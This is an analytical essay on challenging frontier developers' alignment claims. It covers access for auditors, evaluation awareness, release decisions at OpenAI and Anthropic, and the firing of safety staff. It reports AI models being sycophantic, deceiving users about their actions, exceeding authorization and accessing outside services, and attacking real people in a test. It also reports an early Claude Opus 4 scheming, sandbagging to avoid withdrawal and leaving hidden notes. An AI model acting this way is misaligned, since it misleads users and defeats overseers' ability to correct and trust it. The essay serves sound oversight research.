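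The reviewers' strongest objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its support for the premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of analogy. They gave two counter-examples in which a single change got past normal controls and caused severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

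The examples weaken the premise without refuting it. Both were accidents, so neither shows that someone could do such damage on purpose without arousing suspicion. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of $1 billion, the threshold for severe harm that Barrett and colleagues had to set themselves because the argument did not define the term. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", a standard that even the CrowdStrike outage might not meet. Still, DeepMind was making the safety claim, so it needed better evidence for its central premise.

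The reviewers also had questions that reading alone could not answer. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory attached to it. They did not know which Google teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight, which matters at a company with about 185,000 employees. They had no access to any hazard analysis behind the argument and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in its release decision.

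The team was independent and had relevant competence, but it had little access and no formal influence. Its only contact with DeepMind was a clarification before the project and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end. This counts as no documented response on the outcome scale.

### What each kind of access can test

Barrett and colleagues could test whether DeepMind's conclusion followed from its evidence, while the auditing games test whether a model has a concealed tendency. An alignment claim may raise both questions and also include assertions about safeguards, and checking each requires different access.

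| Access | Claim a challenger can test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | The developer's conclusion follows from the evidence it published | Unpublished evidence may point the other way |
| Query access (setting the model questions and tasks) | The model does not do a particular harmful thing in the situations tested | Behaviour may differ in real use |
| Reasoning traces (the working a model writes before it answers) | The model behaved well for acceptable reasons | The written reasoning may omit what mattered |
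| Weights and internal activity | The model has no concealed aim, and does not behave well only because it recognises a test | Experts often cannot interpret what they find |
| Training data and earlier versions | Training did not teach or reward the harmful behaviour | An aim may emerge that no document describes |
| Company records and staff | The safeguards work as described, and the developer reported its tests fully | Little evidence about the model's aims |

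The rows describe different kinds of access and are not ranked from worst to best. A challenger who holds a model's weights still cannot tell whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system, and reading every internal memo may reveal nothing about the model that its developer has failed to notice.

The same tester can also get different access from different companies. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had the full reasoning traces of Anthropic's three models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Contracts can restrict access further.

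*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, which the paper suggests as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

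The levels usefully describe how far an audit depends on the developer's honesty, but an honest developer can be wrong about its own model. An auditor might verify every record the company holds and still miss a hidden goal, because the company missed it too. Level 4 assurance about a developer would therefore not be enough to confirm or refute a claim about a model's aims unless the methods for examining models also improved.

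### When a model recognises a test

Query access is the most common kind of access, and it is directly weakened by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. To measure this ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

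Models can often recognize artificial scenarios. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rated automated audits as less realistic than matching transcripts of real use 95% of the time. The gap narrows substantially when a model picks the most realistic of several possible next steps for the auditor, and when the audit runs inside the same software that real users have.

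Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on judgements about starting wars, adding one sentence that announced an alignment test made all 20 models less willing to start one. But an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a model's own suspicion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A challenger therefore has to find out whether suspicion changed a model's behaviour, rather than dismiss every result from a suspicious model.

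Anthropic uses readings of its models' internal activity to count the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to shape a substantive choice. That share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic does not say how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell how far to discount the company's good results.

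A model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Frequent remarks about testing can also make a model's alignment hard to assess. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model made so many of them. Apollo Research has had the same difficulty with later Claude models.

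One remedy is to interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can do this only with access to the model's internals or with the developer's help. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need such access to counter test awareness that a model does not put into words.

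Evaluation awareness gives much more reason to doubt good results than to excuse bad ones. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

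## Release decisions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

A developer's own staff have the access that outside auditors usually lack, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts and released a flawed update. In September 2026, it cancelled a model that its researchers had criticised. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training a new model.

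A company may delay a model's release because a challenger objected, because something went wrong in public, or because its managers were already cautious. The delay looks the same to outsiders, but it is evidence of effective challenge only if an objection caused it. Managers' caution is welcome, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect the same decision next time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

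On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

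OpenAI explained its decision to launch the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Automated tests had measured the update's skills and some of its behaviour, and separate safety tests had mainly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".

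OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the test results and user feedback were favourable, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

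A critic could have spotted why the numbers were misleading. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn them. Bank supervisors had distrusted users as critics for a similar reason.

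Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and user trials ahead of testers' vibe checks. That criticism is fair, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and to judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers were uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

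The testers had the access they needed and enough competence to notice a fault, though not to identify it, but they lacked influence. OpenAI considered their doubts and launched anyway, which puts their challenge at the bottom of the outcome scale. OpenAI later withdrew the release in response to what it saw during two days of monitoring real use.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It had used tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It now said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and let some users opt in to early trials. These changes gave testers' doubts a formal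 place in the decision, but OpenAI did not say that any tester could insist on a delay.

### The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra

The promise to block launches over deception became relevant again on September 28, 2026, when Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, which also gave it more opportunity to do things nobody had asked for.

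Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse in combination, because a user who gets a false report of an agent's actions may never learn that it exceeded its instructions.

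News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay and quoted Jain as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Later events fit a cancellation better. OpenAI published safety results for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) on 17 November. The company presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model and appears never to have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

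The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than cancelling a flagship model usually would. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models only the week before. OpenAI had new products to sell in the meantime, and it published the successor's system card 50 days after the halt. Managers may be harder to persuade when researchers object to a model and nothing else is ready.

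Zeff attributes the halt to the researchers' concerns, but OpenAI was also under pressure from other events. Kahn (2026) reported in August that it had paused training for two weeks after its own agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Beaumont, the company paused training of its most advanced models again the week before the halt, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI therefore had unusually strong reasons to listen to its researchers, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same objections would have stopped the model without this pressure.

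Still, of the three cases, this is the clearest one in which staff criticism seems to have changed a release, and it belongs at the top of the outcome scale. It is also some evidence that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The GPT-6.1 Astra case did not test the harder part of that promise, which was to listen to testers even when the measurements look good, because the researchers had poor alignment results to support their criticism. The GPT-4o testers had been arguing against the data.

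Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but called for independent oversight and a way to determine how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Jain's statement that the model fell short of the bar is hard to assess without knowing where the bar was or how far short the model fell.

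Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on deceiving users and respecting warnings, and the GPT-6.2 card has one on a form of deception. OpenAI is right to test for such faults before a release. But if developers train against a test, a better score on it becomes weaker evidence that the fault is gone, so a challenger would want new tests that the developer had not used to fix the model.

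### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, so the delay began before there was a model to test. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. ABC News reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

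*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

The essay disclosed two other restrictions, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models, so it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

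The release pause is costly for Anthropic, but it mainly concerns what people might do with a model, so it provides little evidence of how the company responds to doubts about a model's own aims. The limit on internal use is more relevant because monitoring and controls can also restrain a model that acts without permission. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei did not attribute either decision to a particular critic.

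Estimates differ on how much the training delay slows dangerous AI. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That is about 5% to 7% of the six-week postponement, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

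The two judgements are compatible, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic is delaying only one training run. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn before then.

Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. So far, it has adopted this waiting period only as an experiment. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's group projects that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

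Anthropic was also under pressure, even if no incident prompted the delay. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted a company post saying that some senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. Safety staff had resigned publicly that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarked that circumstances sometimes compel Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious. But the letter concerned the whole industry's pace, and nothing public links the delay to a finding that a particular alignment claim is unsound.

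Investors do not seem to have objected to the announcement. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and ABC News reported that they rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading cannot show what a six-week delay will cost. Still, the rise makes the announcement weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay its shareholders disliked.

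One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would invite a whistleblower. Internal schedules from before the decision could settle the question if an independent reviewer were allowed to see them.

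This delay can't be rated on the outcome scale unless evidence of a challenge emerges. It may be the most far-sighted of the three decisions, since Anthropic acted before a faulty model existed, but it provides the least evidence about whether a critic could make the company stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune about earlier slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

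### Who holds the final decision

Both companies have formal bodies that can object to a release. OpenAI set out its arrangements in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, and Anthropic set out its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table gives the bodies' roles as the companies described them in 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Role | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
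| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff who review evidence on severe risks and safeguards | Recommends |
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate | Accepts or rejects the group's advice | Decides |
| OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee | Directors who oversee safety decisions | Can delay a release; the board can reverse management's decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive who oversees compliance with the policy | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
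| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors | Receive the decision and the reasons for it | Informed before the company proceeds |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Staff who look for flaws in the company's alignment methods and assessments, including its risk reports | Advises |

Most of the people best placed to find a fault can only advise. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board steps in. The board committee is more independent of management, but it relies on management or staff to tell it about a dispute in time. Anthropic's scaling officer had something closer to a veto, because the policy required that officer's agreement as well as the chief executive's. But the officer is a company executive with a stake in its success, and so would not meet the independence condition, which an outside reviewer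 could.

These bodies may also never see the problem. OpenAI's checks for severe risk cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the GPT-4o update had a different kind of fault. OpenAI considered the testers' doubts as part of an ordinary product decision. It later admitted that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and formal than its checks for severe risk.

Other developers have published even less about who can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. A regulator could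 not easily show that a company had broken a commitment worded this way.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, against a median of 18%. It was also the only company to describe something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, for which it scored 75%, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether managers had followed the policy. Companies could improve their governance without a scientific advance. One that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

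Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, while a company that grants a clear veto in writing may never use it. But a written right matters most to a researcher whose managers disagree. None of the arrangements in the table lets the person who finds a fault delay a release until someone with authority answers the objection in writing.

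## Dismissals and resignations of safety staff in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three days after news broke that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. At about the same time, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, both with public criticism.

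A right to object does little for employees who expect to lose their jobs for using it. The OpenAI dismissals put the independence of safety staff in doubt, even though outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Both had studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning traces. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak had helped to find out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor this way. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to prevent such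 a loss. This work bears directly on alignment claims, because a developer that cannot follow a model's reasoning has less evidence about the model's aims.

The trouble seems to have begun with a September article in The Information, which reported that Astra used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that the company found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined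 the Hugging Face hack alongside METR.

The three deny being the source of the article, and each describes a different reason for dismissal.

- Korbak said OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and checked with his managers.
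- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. The letter adds that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a public statement, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not tell Forlini that the firings had anything to do with METR. The claim that they did comes mainly from Korbak's account. METR declined to comment to NPR.

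Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety researchers as part of their work. The disagreement is over whether anything confidential left the company and why OpenAI acted. Records could settle some of this. If Wang's account is right, there should be dated requests to the IT department and a message to the executive. The Signal chats are harder to use as evidence, because messages that have disappeared can't show whether there was a leak.

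OpenAI has a reasonable case for being strict. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be valuable to a rival. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. And a company can't describe a leak in detail without repeating what leaked. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the employees themselves a written account of what they had done, if Korbak is right that he never got one.

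### The effect on colleagues

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board committee that can delay a release. They wrote that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff no longer knew what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

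Even if OpenAI fired the three only because they were careless with secrets, the dismissals could still discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators. A colleague who doesn't know which act they were fired for would be wise to stop messaging METR. Outside evaluators often depend on staff to tell them which records exist, so they would lose some of their access without the company refusing them anything.

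The public evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have an obvious stake. There is also some evidence against a general purge of critics. In July, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. OpenAI could therefore have dismissed many more people if it wanted to punish everyone who disagreed with it. The facts better fit a narrower worry that contact with outsiders is riskier for staff than dissent inside the company.

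OpenAI has had similar disputes before. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026) named as Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed plans for AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

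These cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, though they look bad together. Like other employees, safety staff sometimes break rules, and journalists are more likely to report it when OpenAI fires one of them than when it fires a salesperson. To tell whether the stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts, an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI dismisses comparable staff who have not raised concerns, and how it treats those staff when they commit similar offences.

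Employees can also keep their jobs and still be ignored. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, which cited the New York Times. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than live use because the monitors' builders already know what happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had pointed to a gap the company could have closed. Their warning belongs at the bottom of the outcome scale because there is no record that it changed anything in time to help.

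### Two resignations

Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack had contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and that the resignation had caught lawmakers' attention. It did not name the researcher, but the researcher's warnings match Coxon's. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

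The effect of Coxon's departure is hard to judge. The hack had already alarmed people, and the staff letter calling for a slower pace came out in July. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, but Amodei did not attribute the decision to a critic.

Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra gives that reply some support. Someone in Robinson's position would be unusually well placed to know whether a published safety report reflected the evidence behind it. But a complaint about culture is hard to check, and OpenAI can answer it in equally general terms. A claim that a specific report omitted a specific test would be harder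 to dismiss, although making it could breach a duty of confidentiality.

### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). People who had already left give some of the reasons for leaving.

Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that broadly matches human abilities. He left in October 2024 after more than six years, saying OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported. He also thought people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could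 publish about risk. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that it had become difficult to ensure principles truly guided actions, according to ABC15.

Korbak and colleagues, who can no longer stay at OpenAI themselves, made one of the better arguments for staying. They wrote that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and they urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Their argument carries some weight because they had good reason to tell others to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has shown that an insider can also say alarming things in public. In September, he gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. A senior researcher probably has more freedom to say this than a new recruit does.

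The disagreement is partly about how much influence insiders have. If managers sometimes stop a release because researchers object, as they seem to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, a mass departure would remove a check that outsiders cannot yet replace. If managers would stop those releases anyway, or stop them only under outside pressure, safety staff may mainly be giving the company credibility.

The people most willing to object are probably the most likely to resign in response to an appeal like Bengio's, so the remaining reviewers could be more compliant. A person who resigns gains independence but loses access, and what they know soon goes out of date when a company releases new models every few weeks. Resignation may therefore do the most good when the employee has a specific finding that the company refuses to act on, and can lawfully take it to someone with the power to investigate.

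### Legal and contractual protection

The staff protections in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other protections cover more people but were not written with AI safety in mind.

| Protection | What it covers | Main gap | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reports of a catastrophic danger, or of a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with authority to act | Disclosures to outside safety groups or the press | The dismissed researchers' letter does not invoke it |
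| California's general whistleblower law | Reports of suspected lawbreaking, by any employee, to government or a superior | Conduct that is dangerous but legal | The letter does not invoke it either |
| Federal securities rules | Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of possible securities violations | Safety problems that do not involve misleading investors | OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 about restrictive staff agreements |
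| Internal reporting channels | Concerns raised inside the company; SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel | The company investigates itself | Outsiders rarely learn of reports |
| Limits on non-disparagement and equity clauses | Public criticism by former staff | Confidential information, and shares that have not yet vested | The dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week |

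The last row largely stems from a scandal at OpenAI in May 2024. Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from those promises and said it would not take back vested equity. Anthropic promised in its 2024 scaling policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

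Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. In a dispute over pretext, OpenAI would then have to produce its reasons instead of referring to a breach of trust. The rule helps only employees who reported to someone the law recognises.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on social media that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. Nolan quotes him as adding that they probably shouldn't be protected. There is a good reason for that view, because protection could let an employee hand trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But without it, staff are protected when they take a technical warning to officials, who may lack the expertise to judge it, and not when they take it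 to the evaluators best able to understand it.

The California attorney general issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Staff with relevant evidence of lawbreaking could take it to the attorney general with more legal protection than they would have in a Signal chat. That option does little for the everyday exchanges that evaluators need, such as an engineer explaining why a log looks odd, because hardly anyone would think to report those to a prosecutor.

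The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer questions about the three dismissals by 13 November. A promise would help less than clear rules on outside contacts and a review of disputed dismissals by someone who does not report to OpenAI's management. The reviewer could read the evidence in confidence, so the company could show it had a fair reason without publishing its secrets. Without such a review, OpenAI's safety staff fail the independence condition even if all three dismissals were justified, because the company they criticise also decides, in private, whether they have broken its rules.

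## Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

A developer can't fire an outside evaluator, but it can decline to hire one again. In spring 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release the early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested, or to use it inside the company. Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing, and published the advice that May in its *System Card* (2025) for the finished model.

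Apollo's advice is the clearest early case of an outside evaluator opposing a release because of how a model behaved rather than what criminals might do with it. But Apollo had tested a snapshot of the model from partway through training, and Anthropic released a later version.

### What Apollo tested and saw

Apollo tested the snapshot for scheming by putting it in invented situations where deception would help it reach a goal. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (June 2025) describes the main variants. With a "strong goal nudge", Apollo gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, while with no nudge it only stated the goal. One test gave no goal at all, so any scheming had to come from something the model had learned in training.

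The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It also took more initiative than earlier models, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future versions of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

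Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. The attempts would probably have failed, and one script, meant to keep restoring the model's preferred settings, contained an error that would have stopped it from working. The snapshot was also worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models. Apollo objected to how often the snapshot schemed. Where deception was useful, the rates were so high that Apollo advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

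The model also schemed at least some of the time in almost every test without a nudge. This worried Apollo because the model was deceiving people to advance a goal that nobody had urged it to pursue.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the snapshot, and it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It said most of the problem arose because the snapshot deferred far too readily to harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

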